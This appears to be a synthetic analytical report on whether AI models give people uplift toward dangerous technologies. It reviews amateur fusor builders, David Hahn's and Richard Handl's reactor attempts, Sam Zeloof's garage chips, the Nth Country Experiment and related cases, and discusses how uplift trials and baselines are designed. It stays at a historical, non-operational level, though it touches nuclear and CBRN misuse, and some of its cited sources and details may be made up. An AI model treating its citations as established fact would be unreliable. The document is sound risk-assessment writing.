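# Lone Amateurs, Expert Engineering and AI Uplift: What the Cases and Trials Show About Misuse Risk

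## The argument from amateurs and the terms it uses

In the argument from amateurs, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite people with no formal training in a field who built something that most people would expect only from a professional laboratory. They treat these cases as evidence about what dangerous technology AI models might help everyone else build. For example, Aidan McMillan, a young hobbyist in Dallas, built a fusor, a small device that uses electric fields to fuse hydrogen nuclei and consumes far more energy than it produces. Carl Willis, a nuclear engineering professor, brought a neutron detector to Dallas and concluded that the fusor was producing at least 150,000 neutrons per second, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

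A fusor is not a weapon. Cases like McMillan's matter to the AI debate because of a worry that curiosity, public information and a patient chatbot might also carry someone through a biological or chemical weapons project. With X standing for the feat in question, the argument runs:

1. Someone without formal training did X.
2. So formal expertise was not necessary for X.
3. AI supplies much of what that person had to find alone.
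4. So more people can now do X.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound but establishes little. One example refutes the claim that nobody can do X without a degree, but it does not show that X needs no expertise, because people can acquire expertise without a degree. An amateur works outside any profession or institution in the field and may be highly skilled, whereas a novice has little or no hands-on experience of it. *Amateur scientists tinkering with fusors* (Physics Today, 2008) describes Frank Sanns, a 51-year-old who spent his nights working on a fusion device in his garage. He was an amateur but not a novice. If the "more people" in the conclusion are novices, his example does little to support it.

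The word "alone" in premise 3 is often wrong. Willis had helped another hobbyist, Dwyer, build a fusor decades before Dwyer recruited him as a witness for McMillan's. Willis also credits expert mentors with developing his skills. Where a project depended on mentors, an AI model has to replace a mentor, which is harder than replacing a library. Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that other people were held back by a lack of what AI supplies. If they lacked parts or did not want to spend a year on the project, better explanations will not produce many more builders.

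### One case, two conclusions

Fourteen years before ChatGPT's release, Sanns belonged to a small subculture that was building fusors in basements and back yards from a 1960s design by Philo Farnsworth. A skeptic can conclude that the barrier was already low, so AI adds little.

In August 2024 a 20-year-old announced that he had built a fusor at home from mail-order parts, with Anthropic's Claude as his tutor, and Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* greeted the feat as the arrival of the "AI natives." On this reading information and persistence are enough for such a project, and since a chatbot supplies the information and makes it easier to persist, AI adds a great deal. (TechSpot's *Math student builds fusion reactor at home with help from Claude AI* reported that engineers on campus had helped as well, and that the device had not yet achieved fusion.)

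Both camps accept premises 1 and 2. They disagree about how many people could have done X before AI, and a single success cannot settle that. If half of all determined hobbyists could build a fusor unaided, AI could at most double the number who succeed. If only one in 10,000 could, AI could increase that number several thousandfold. McMillan's fusor is compatible with either figure, as is the case of David Hahn, the American teenager who tried to build a reactor in a shed in the 1990s. Failed projects seldom reach the newspapers, and this selection effect makes the true figure even harder to estimate.

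### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is what the same people achieve without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. Amazon's researchers define uplift in much this way: Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count only the increase over what a person could achieve with other public tools, such as a search engine, the open literature and community forums. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

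Suppose that 5 in 100 people complete a task with the internet alone and 10 in 100 complete it when they also have an AI model. As a difference, the uplift is 5 percentage points. As a ratio it is 2, a doubling. In symbols, with p₀ for the baseline success rate and p₁ for the rate with AI, the difference is p₁ − p₀ and the ratio is p₁/p₀. The difference translates directly into extra successes: if 1,000 people try, 50 more of them succeed. The ratio carries no such information. A rise from 5 in a million to 10 in a million is also a doubling, and among 1,000 people it would probably produce no extra success at all. (Whether so small a rise is tolerable depends on how much harm one success could do.)

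The baseline also limits how much uplift a study can find. If 90 in 100 people manage a task unaided, AI can add at most 10 percentage points, a ratio of about 1.1 between the aided and unaided success rates. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had this problem in a pilot at Los Alamos, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Their volunteers without AI mostly completed the chosen procedure, with some help from staff, so the task was poorly suited to detecting any uplift that occurred.

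A published ratio also doesn't show, on its own, whether a group mostly fails or mostly succeeds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). At that ratio, novices with AI would be about 21 percent accurate if the baseline were 5 percent, and about 83 percent accurate if it were 20 percent.

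Uplift also depends on which tools the people without AI may use. Zhang and colleagues allowed them ordinary internet search but no language models, and had them avoid Google's AI summaries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Its threshold for biological and chemical risk is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices relative to unlimited access to those tools, and the company tracks a danger only if it is "net new," meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome with 2021 tools. A 2021 baseline measures the effect of AI as a whole since then, while a baseline of today's tools, including free AI models, measures what one more release would change. Both measures are reasonable, but a model can score high on the first and close to zero on the second.

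Measuring uplift against a baseline that is updated each year can hide a large cumulative increase behind small annual ones. If success at a task rises from 5 percent to 8, then 12, then 17 with each year's models, the uplift over the previous year's tools is only 3, 4 and 5 points. The uplift over the starting point is 12 points, which more than triples the success rate. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and one of them called this the "boiling frog" problem.

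The word "uplift" does not settle any of these choices, because organizations use it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI institute applies it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements between one model and the next. Paskov and colleagues add that the term is a misnomer, because some studies find no gain. A usable claim therefore has to name the people, the task and the comparison.

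The argument should also state what share of novices AI would enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's threshold, objects that the wording could mean 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Definitions of a novice also differ. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course and no completed degree, while Zhang and colleagues recruited people from English and philosophy alongside science students who could program.

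### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a stranger can learn from a written account. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell," and he called the part we cannot tell tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined it as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions.

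His example is a measurement on sapphire crystals. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how long it rings after being struck. A group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, and for about 20 years nobody in the West came close. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The Glasgow group measured a Q of over 100 million in June 1999, after another visit and week of work.

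Much of the difficulty lay in the thread the crystal hung from. It needed a trace of grease, and the Moscow group had said so in a book, even suggesting pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. The visitor greased his fine silk thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin. They also learned patience from him. They would have accepted a result after a morning of identical readings, but he went on for days, making tiny changes.

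Biosecurity scholars divide tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) takes the division from *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014), which adapted it from Collins.

Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but seldom do. For example, a baker might leave out of her recipe that her oven runs hot. The Moscow visitor did his exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum to halve the waiting time, a detail unlikely to appear in a journal article.

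Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the hands and eyes. The website Commoncog gives the examples of riding a bicycle, playing a guitar and hitting a tennis backhand. Someone can read an entirely correct book on cycling and still fall off a bicycle.

Communal tacit knowledge is spread across the members of a group. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of an undergraduate team in iGEM, an annual competition in which students build biological systems. The members soon split into modelers and laboratory workers. One student who had meant to do some of both gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because the project left no time to learn the basics. The team could do things that no single member could. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that such knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up.

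Weak tacit knowledge looks like the easiest of the three for AI to supply, since a model only has to put an unwritten trick into words. Somatic knowledge takes practice no matter who gives the instructions, though good coaching may shorten it. For communal knowledge, it is unclear how far a model can stand in for missing colleagues. Scholars disagree on whether the need for any of this knowledge protects against misuse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that novices cannot judge the advice a model gives them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes a 2025 paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, who think that models can articulate much of what people call tacit.

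This disagreement predates chatbots. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a "conundrum" in synthetic biology, the field that hopes to make biology as predictable as engineering. If tacit knowledge still matters there, outsiders will struggle and there is less reason to worry about security, but the worry grows if engineering methods remove the need for that knowledge. The two readings of the fusor cases are almost the same, with AI in place of engineering methods.

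### Four possible bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step or resource that most limits whether, or how fast, a project succeeds. For an amateur it may be explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, materials and equipment, or time and persistence, depending on the field. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the information needed for nuclear weapons is extensive and classified, and that fissile material and specialized equipment are also physical barriers. In biology, Romero-Severson and colleagues think skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person, so they separate "real uplift," a gain in what people can do at the bench, from gains in what they know.

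A toy calculation shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose a project succeeds only if the person gets past all four obstacles, with chances of 40 percent for explicit knowledge, 25 percent for tacit knowledge, 1 percent for materials and 50 percent for persistence. Multiplying these gives 5 successes in 10,000 attempts. An AI model that raises the first figure to 80 percent doubles the successes to 10, but the other 9,990 attempts still fail, nearly all of them because the person can't get the materials. The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent, which real ones are not. People who persist gain skill, those with money can buy equipment, and a model that saves someone a month of confusion may also keep that person from giving up.

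Persistence is easy to overlook because success stories condense the long effort involved. Collins points out that someone who believed that cycling takes one minute to learn would give up after a few falls and conclude that bicycles do not work. He proposes that scientists publish how hard a result was to get, and gives an imaginary example of 17 months and around 165 runs before the first success, then about seven runs for each new sample. The second figure matters as much as the first because some skills, such as golf, remain difficult after the first success, unlike cycling, which stays easy once learned. A person who has done something once may therefore be unable to do it again on demand.

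### The case record

Accounts of amateurs rarely include the same facts, so they are hard to compare. This report therefore uses a case record, a set of seven questions applied to every case, whether it involves a hobbyist or a terrorist. The table lists the questions and answers them for a harmless example, Collins's sapphire measurement.

| Entry | Question | Sapphire measurement in Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
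| Prior skill | What could the person already do? | Professional experimental physicists |
| Human help | Who advised, taught or checked? | A Moscow expert, over several visits |
| Money | What did it cost? | Not reported |
| Time | How long did it take, and how many attempts? | About a year from the first visit, with many failed runs |
| Materials | What was hard to get? | Good crystals and suitable thread |
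| Result | What worked, and who confirmed it? | A Q of over 100 million, later repeated at Stanford |
| Main obstacle | Which bottleneck held the project up longest? | Mostly tacit knowledge |

Nobody can observe uplift in a single case, because a person builds a given device for the first time only once, and we can't see how the same attempt would have gone without the chatbot. Estimating uplift requires comparing a group that works with AI to one that works without it, ideally in a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to the groups by chance.

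Filling in the last row is a matter of judgment. After his first stay in Glasgow, the Moscow expert left a piece of sapphire behind. The group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it and never got a high reading. When they wrote to him, he went back to his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. The obstacle for those three weeks had been the material, although everyone involved had reason to blame technique. Collins could establish this because he interviewed the people concerned. Most newspaper stories about a reactor in a garage are based on less evidence.

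## Hobbyists who built sophisticated devices before chatbots

David Hahn and Richard Handl tried to build nuclear reactors at home, but neither succeeded. The hobbyists who build fusors, and Sam Zeloof, who made microchips in his parents' garage, mostly achieved their goals. People cite all of these cases in arguments about what one determined person can do, often in exaggerated form.

### Hahn's potting shed

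Hahn was a teenager in the Detroit suburbs who set out to build a breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel as it runs. His story is better documented than most thanks to the journalist Ken Silverstein, whose *The Radioactive Boy Scout* (1998) drew on a five-hour interview with Hahn and on conversations with his family, his friends and the officials who cleaned up after him. The British publisher of Silverstein's later book, *The Radioactive Boyscout*, says that Hahn "built a nuclear reactor in his shed."

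Hahn built a crude neutron source and later a taped-together pile of radioactive materials, which he modeled on a diagram in one of his father's college textbooks. Neither was a reactor. A reactor needs a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Hahn knew he had nowhere near enough of the right material for one. bc, a member of the physics mailing list Phys-L, quoted a colleague's objection that the magazine story "never gets as far as actually making any fissionable material."

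Even the claim that Hahn built a neutron source rests largely on his word. His Geiger counter could not detect neutrons, so he pointed the source at something that should react to them and took the clicks that followed as evidence of the reaction. State radiation experts surveyed the shed in November 1994 and found heavy contamination, including a vegetable can that gave about 1,000 times the normal background reading, but no neutron source. Hahn's mother, afraid of losing her house, had already thrown most of the shed's contents in the trash. Dave Minnaar, the state expert who had questioned Hahn, first heard of the neutron sources from Silverstein years later.

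When Hahn began nuclear experiments at 15, he had been doing chemistry at home for about five years and had ruined his bedroom in the process. His stepmother's father gave him his first chemistry book when he was ten, and he was reading college textbooks at 12. By 14 he had made a high explosive. He paid for his work with after-school jobs. In nuclear physics, though, he started with only what he had learned for a Boy Scout merit badge.

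The part of Hahn's story most relevant to the argument about AI is how he got his information. He wrote up to 20 letters a day to government agencies and trade groups, posing as a physics teacher. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear materials in the United States, corresponded with him and answered his technical questions. The exchange resembled a conversation with an AI model in that the expert was patient and well informed, answered in writing, and couldn't check who was asking. When a version of the neutron source worked less well than Hahn had hoped, he wrote again and got an explanation. He later said that the commission had given him all the information he needed and that he only had to get the materials.

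Silverstein agrees about the materials, and calls the lack of any legal way to obtain them "by far his chief impediment." Hahn partly got around this by using aliases and cover stories and collecting small amounts from consumer goods. He ended up with enough to contaminate a shed but far too little for a chain reaction. The official had assured "Professor Hahn" that the dangers were slight because anyone holding a hazardous quantity would need a license. The official was wrong about the danger to Hahn and his neighbors, but the difficulty of getting material did keep Hahn far from building a reactor.

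He also lacked some knowledge, mostly about things he hadn't asked his correspondents, who could answer his questions but couldn't see what he was doing in the shed. He spoiled one attempt at purification by misjudging the chemistry. He handled dangerous materials with very little protection, and began to dismantle the pile only after his Geiger counter picked up radiation five doors down the street. A *Scientific American* review of Silverstein's book notes that he seems to have kept believing that any harm would be minor, even after several trips to the emergency room.

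In Silverstein's article, at least seven people or groups helped Hahn, most of them without knowing what they were helping with. They included the person who gave him the chemistry book, the official, a company's customer-service representative, a shopkeeper, hospital staff who remembered him from his merit badge, a friend who took something he needed from a college chemistry department, and another friend who warned him that real reactors have controls. None of them ever watched him work, so he had plenty of help but no supervision, which is nearly the reverse of what most young fusor builders have.

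Police found radioactive material in David Hahn's car in August 1994 while investigating a reported tire theft. The cleanup the following June cost about $60,000.

### Handl's kitchen

In 2011, seventeen years after Hahn's arrest, Richard Handl attempted something similar with access to the internet. Handl, a 31-year-old Swede who collected chemical elements and had lost his factory job, spent about six months trying to produce a nuclear reaction in his apartment in Ängelholm. He ordered most of his radioactive materials from foreign companies, and the project cost him 5,000 to 6,000 kronor. One experiment blew up on the stove. He described his progress on a blog called Richard's Reactor.

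Then he asked the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority whether the project was legal. Police detained him in July 2011 and took the materials and his computer. A court convicted him in 2014 and fined him 13,600 kronor, more than twice what the project had cost.

Newspapers around the world accurately reported that a man had tried to build a reactor in his kitchen, but there is no evidence that he produced any nuclear reaction. Because the police intervened, it is unclear what else would have stopped him, but small purchases of radioactive material would have left him with the same shortage as Hahn.

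The two cases allow a crude comparison between an amateur who relied on letters and one who had the web. Handl could look up in an evening what had taken Hahn weeks of correspondence, and he could order materials from home. This better access was not enough to get him as far as Hahn. The comparison can't show that access made no difference, though, because Handl may have got less far because he spent only six months on the project and had less practice in chemistry.

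### The fusor builders and their standards of proof

The gas in a fusor glows purple when it becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles, but the glow doesn't prove that fusion is happening. The evidence for fusion is neutrons, which are invisible, so a builder also needs a neutron detector to find out whether the fusor works.

Richard Hull, an electronics engineer in Virginia, took up fusors in late 1997, after the science-fiction author and electrical technologist Tom Ligon brought a demonstration model to his house. *How to fusion reactor* (2008), a blog post that reproduces parts of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that Ligon's model lit up but produced no fusion. Hull already knew a good deal about high voltage and radioactivity. Will Dunn's December 2020 profile in the New Statesman reports that Hull had owned a Geiger counter since he was eight and built giant electrical transformers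 for fun. His first run still produced no fusion, and he spent about six months learning to operate the machine before the plasma burned brightly.

Hull dates his first fusion to February 6, 1999, on the roster he keeps at fusor.net, the hobby's main forum. Anyone who wants to join him in the forum's "Neutron Club" must post pictures of the fusor with a neutron detector or similar evidence beside it, and publish the full data from the run. Any member may then question the applicant. In 2020 Hull added a higher rank, mainly for builders whose neutrons had made another substance radioactive, a harder standard to meet than a brief reading on a counter. He also emptied the list of people who had only produced a glow, because it had filled up with "feckless DIY folks." He asked anyone who wished to return for photographs of working instruments, and about three months later nobody had applied.

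Hahn's neutron source would not have met these standards. He had no neutron detector, and nobody who understood the subject ever examined his readings.

The forum also provides rare evidence about people who tried and did not finish. In an early message, *Current list of fusioneers*, Hull sorted the 16 active hobbyists he knew of, including himself, by how far they had got. Eight were assembling parts, five had a glow and three had produced neutrons. Of the 13 who had not yet achieved fusion, only Ligon, who also worked on a professional fusion project, appears among the successful builders on Hull's roster of early 2024. Some of the other 12 may have succeeded without reporting it, and others probably lost interest. But all of them had been keen enough to be listed as active builders, and they had access to the design and the forum.

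Difficulty finding information can't have stopped most of them. The basic design was decades old, and the forum had introductory guides, 99.5 percent of which Hull credits to himself. The hardware was harder. In another early message, *Vacuum technology and costs*, Hull reported spending most of a winter on his neutron detector and on finding better vacuum fittings, and complained that it was hard to make the whole assembly airtight. Costs also grew. In a thread about budgets, Hull (2001) compared the $300 to $600 he had advertised for a beginner's fusor with the about $13,000 he had spent himself.

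Joe Zambelli, the third amateur to succeed, had been working on his fusor for about two years. According to Hull's *New Fusioner! #3*, he began operating it only that summer and had been getting neutrons for a month and a half. Hull believed Zambelli had read the forum without posting on it. If so, written advice was enough for at least one builder, although Hull does not mention what skills Zambelli already had or who else he knew.

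Practice with tools seems to shorten the work considerably. Bob Reite, a forum member who designed his machine for fusion from the outset, went from first plasma to first fusion in less than two months. Hull attributed this to the lifetime's skills, spare cash, "fabulous junk boxes" and machine tools that older builders like himself and Reite had. He thought young people had short attention spans, few hands-on skills and hardly any money.

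Young builders often rely on adults for what they lack. Steven Udotong, a 16-year-old in New Jersey, had a physicist mother and an engineer father. WHYY's *South Jersey teen's love of science leads him to build nuclear fusor* reports that he and his mother had spent more than $3,000 on a fusor that was still unfinished. Over six years, 47 students at one school worked with two physicist mentors on a device that earned them a place on the list for machines that glow. Hull's roster explicitly allows an "amateur" to have had money, donated equipment and professional guidance.

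Aidan McMillan, the boy in Dallas whose fusor Los Alamos helped to verify, is the clearest example. His parents have no scientific background, but they had founded a makerspace for teenagers, which is about as useful. They bought most of the parts online and obtained the fuel gas from an industrial supplier. Gibson (2026), in *First in fusion*, describes a boy who had to look up every word of some of the things he read, and who spent his weekends and holidays at the workshop while his mother sat knitting. Adults who knew something about high voltage supervised him. The work took about four years. (Most of that time fell after the release of ChatGPT, but Gibson mentions Google and no chatbot.)

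Proving the result took further work. McMillan's mother wrote to Los Alamos, where her email reached Robert Dwyer, who had built a fusor as a teenager. Dwyer brought in his former mentor, Carl Willis. Gibson dates the mentoring to "decades ago," although the forum's roster lists a Robert Dwyer as joining the Neutron Club in November 2017. In 2003, Willis had become the second amateur to make a material radioactive with a fusor's neutrons. Few 12-year-olds can have their work checked by someone with that experience, and McMillan could because the hobby has kept its veterans for a quarter of a century. The student who built a fusor in 2024 with Claude as his tutor was taking up the same well-documented hobby.

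Most builders don't go much further once they have succeeded. Hull estimates in a FAQ that 95 percent of successful builders never reached a significant level of activation, which means making other materials radioactive. Many of them just wanted to achieve fusion, and moved on once they had. A place on the roster therefore shows that someone got a machine to work once, under favorable conditions and with friendly experts looking on, but not that they could scale it up or build a different machine later.

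### Zeloof's garage

Sam Zeloof finished his first integrated circuit, a set of electronic components on one piece of silicon, in 2018, during his last year of high school. *Second IC*, on his website, describes it as an amplifier with six transistors and his second chip, from his last year of college, as a grid of 100 transistors for testing his process. Neither was a processor, though the phrase "computer chips," which both Zeloof and articles about homemade chips use, may suggest one. Intel's first processor had 2,200 transistors. Zeloof's first chip was still a real achievement because he made it by photolithography, the industry's method of printing patterns onto silicon with light. Jeri Ellsworth, another hobbyist, had earlier made transistors and logic gates at home, but she wired them by hand.

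Zeloof was a licensed radio amateur who knew electronics, but chipmaking was new to him. Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018) found none of the main equipment in footage of his workshop from 2016. He had made his first simple transistors by early 2017, so it took him around two years in all to make a working chip. Learning to use the equipment was harder than getting it, which Hackaday thought was relatively easy because Zeloof bought most of it cheaply on eBay and lived near Princeton, where colleges throw out good things.

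Zeloof's own estimate gives the equipment more weight. Much of it arrived broken, and Boing Boing's *High school student built chip fab in his garage* (2017) quotes him telling IEEE Spectrum that getting, building and fixing it was "half of the whole journey." The two views are compatible, because repairing equipment such as a vacuum pump also teaches a person a fair amount about how it works.

Zeloof went back to old books and patents because newer ones describe processes that need very expensive machines. Chipmakers in the 1970s used equipment closer to what he could afford, and they wrote down much of what they did. He had to find methods he could use in his garage and then adapt them. For his second chip, he avoided one of the hardest and most dangerous steps by buying silicon wafers on which a factory had already laid down the necessary layers. He paid $45 for 25 wafers.

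He spent the rest of the time practicing. When he first set up a chamber for coating silicon with metal, none of the coatings conducted electricity, and he took some time to work out that stray oxygen was turning the metal into oxide. About two years later, he used the failed samples to make another kind of electronic component. The first chip took 66 steps and about 12 hours per run. On a good day, as many as 80 percent of the devices worked, but devices made on the same day could behave quite differently. Of the first 15 copies of the second chip, he knew of one that worked completely and at least two that mostly worked.

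He could at least find out quickly whether a run had worked, because an electrical tester shows within minutes whether a transistor switches. When a run failed, he lost a day and learned something. Fusor builders get slower and more ambiguous feedback, since an absence of neutrons may mean a leak, a wrong setting or a bad detector. One student team ran its fusor for about a week in 2010 at every combination of voltage and pressure it could manage, detected nothing, and took the chamber apart to clean it. Hahn's readings were so indirect that he could have been wrong for months without noticing.

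Zeloof also had help. He thanks his parents for giving him space and encouragement and for paying the electricity bill. ICQ Podcast's *Young Radio Ham Makes Own Integrated Circuits* reports that Ellsworth's videos were a key moment for him because they showed that someone had made transistors at home. A supporter donated a machine for attaching wires to chips. Suppliers would not ship photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that photolithography depends on, to a private address, and Zeloof suggests that a hobbyist needs friends in an industrial or academic laboratory to get it. His school, however, refused him an independent study that would have given him more time.

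### How alone they were

Of the four main cases, Handl's is the closest to that of a lone amateur. He had no known help except from the companies that sold to him, and he achieved the least. McMillan and Zeloof, whose projects are the two with confirmed results, both had family support, a workshop and experienced people to learn from, if only by video. Four cases can't establish a rule, however, and Handl stopped sooner than the others, whether or not by choice.

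Helpers did different jobs. Some explained things, which is the job a chatbot can most readily take over. Others supplied money, space or parts, which a chatbot can't do, though it may help someone search for them. Willis inspected the machine in person. Hahn had plenty of explanations but nobody to inspect his work in person.

| | Hahn | Handl | McMillan (fusor) | Zeloof (first chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
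| Prior skill | Five years of home chemistry | Element collector, former factory worker | None; began as a child | Radio amateur, new to chipmaking |
| Human help | At least seven helpers, no supervision | None known beyond sellers | Parents, makerspace adults, two fusor veterans | Parents, Ellsworth's videos, a donor, laboratory contacts |
| Money | Total not reported | 5,000 to 6,000 kronor | Not reported | Not reported |
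| Time | Under three years | About six months | About four years | About two years |
| Materials | No legal route to what he needed | Small purchases from abroad | Mostly bought online | Second-hand machines, often broken |
| Result | Unconfirmed neutron source, contaminated shed | No known nuclear reaction | Fusion, confirmed by an expert | Working amplifier, tested by its maker |
| Main obstacle | Materials | Probably materials; police ended it | Time and persistence | Repairing equipment and learning to use it |

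Explicit knowledge does not appear in the bottom row, partly because of which devices these hobbyists built. Fusors and simple chips had worked for decades before any of the hobbyists began, and earlier builders had published a great deal about how to make them. When information is already plentiful, the bottleneck is bound to be something else. A design that is secret or has never worked could hold an amateur up at the first step.

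The fusor is weak evidence about dangerous devices, although people cite it most often. Its builders start from a proven design and can buy the parts openly. When the vacuum leaks, they can post a photograph and get advice from people who have fixed the same problem. Someone building a weapon in secret could not ask for help this way and might not have a proven design. An AI model might replace some of the missing advice, but we can infer very little about how much from a child's success with a fusor.

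## Nuclear designs from public sources and the gap between design and device

Governments have classified nuclear weapon designs since 1945, so nobody can look one up the way a hobbyist looks up a fusor. Outsiders have still worked out a good deal from public sources. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked newly qualified physicists to design a bomb without secret information. A Princeton student described a bomb in a term paper in the 1970s, and a truck driver later spent decades reconstructing the designs of the two bombs dropped on Japan. None of them had nuclear material or built a weapon.

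### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to discuss the "Nth country problem," the prospect that an unknown number of other countries would follow. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, set up an experiment to test whether a small country could design a bomb using only unclassified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published the main reports on the experiment, although the Energy Department blacked out most of their substance.

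The participants' task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield. Their only guidance on the yield was that a few such weapons should make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations.

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden had all received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had worked on radioactive decay, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that physicists typically came to Livermore without training in several subjects that weapons work depends on. The three were therefore novices at weapon design, but James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the reports, put them in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. When asked whether any three physicists could have done as well, he suggested that they could not.

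The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask Livermore's staff to run calculations and experiments, as long as the staff used only methods from the open literature. The committee overseeing the project communicated with the physicists in writing, because a member's expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. Support staff were to answer requests and volunteer nothing, which Dobson and colleagues compare to confirming that a road goes to Boston without telling the driver that he is going the wrong way.

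Few amateurs have had help this good, but the physicists, like David Hahn with his official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, got answers only to the questions they thought to ask. They came to see finding the right questions as a major part of the problem.

Livermore had expected the work to take one year. Dobson and Pipkorn began half-time, Selden joined full-time in the spring of 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. By December 1966 they had put in about three person-years. Almost half of that went into the final report and other documents, leaving a little over one and a half person-years for the design itself. They could have finished sooner with an easier type of weapon, but they chose a harder one, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

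The laboratory left most of a weapons program out of the experiment. It ignored the treaties that a real country might have had to break. It also excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, which Dobson and colleagues call the first major technical problem. The physicists worked only on the second, the design.

### How good the design was

In April 1967 Livermore's test group told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested, and gave them the results. Those results are still secret, and historians disagree about how good they were.

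The most careful skeptic, the historian Alex Wellerstein, pieces together what the censors left of the laboratory's internal critique in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012). Livermore's own calculations, using programs the physicists did not have, gave different values for two of their numbers, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that the design may not have been a flop but that "we have no evidence that it was a success." The best evidence he found was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank took the two remaining physicists aside after a farewell presentation and told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein calls that phrase fairly empty and suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

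The 1969 report, which the Archive published 13 years after Wellerstein wrote, gives better evidence. Frank says in it that two facts about the experiment are unclassified: that it took place and that it succeeded. On April 10 the committee had given the physicists a party to celebrate "N = 6," with a cake welcoming them to the club of nuclear powers. (The report also dates the test results to that month, so Dobson may have misremembered how he learned the verdict.) The laboratory evidently thought the physicists had done what it asked.

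This is consistent with the reviewers' doubts, because a design can be good enough to explode even if its designers are badly wrong about the size of the explosion. That is probably the fairest reading of the documents. Such an error would have mattered more to a country that wanted a reliable weapon than to a terrorist.

Later accounts of the Nth Country Experiment exaggerate what the documents show. The summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) attributes a working bomb design to three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge," although one had written a doctoral thesis on radioactive decay. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) says the design had as much explosive force as the Hiroshima bomb, but the documents put it only in the same order of magnitude. In 2026 Nautilus described a "ragtag group" recruited for a Pentagon project, although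 Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and was selective in hiring physicists.

The experiment also had no comparison group. A second team with the same library but no staff to run its calculations would have shown how much the laboratory's support contributed. The result applies to excellent physicists backed by a weapons laboratory, and we can only guess how people with less skill or support would have done.

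### A student and a truck driver

John Aristotle Phillips had less of both. He was an undergraduate in physics and engineering who needed a good grade in a seminar on arms control. As Lange recounts in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, Phillips collected the public information on building an atomic bomb and filled one gap with a guess. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who taught the seminar with Harold Feiveson, was enthusiastic, and Phillips got an A. He wasn't a complete outsider. His father was a Yale engineering professor, according to a press report quoted by the website Knowol.

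We Are the Mighty, a military news site, says that Phillips's professor thought the design would probably work and that Frank Chilton, a nuclear physicist in California, agreed. According to the press report, Chilton said Phillips had overcome some of the major pitfalls "in building a nuclear device," though Phillips hadn't built anything. People at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work. Wellerstein notes that critics of Phillips's design, and of another homemade one by Dimitri Rotow, raised the same objection as the Livermore reviewers, that a designer has little reason to be confident without tests.

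The story has since grown. Time later wrote that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. In Lange's version, the French and the Pakistanis phoned to ask for a copy, and Phillips politely refused.

John Coster-Mullen tried to establish how two historical nuclear weapons had worked, whereas Phillips and the Livermore physicists proposed weapons that nobody had built. He had been a commercial photographer, drove a truck at night and never finished college. MPR News' *North Korea designed a nuke. So did this truck driver* (2017) explains that he began in 1993 with a plan to sell accurate models for the 50th anniversary of the bombings. He wrote a brochure to go with them and sold no models, but he kept revising the brochure for 24 years, until it was a 431-page book.

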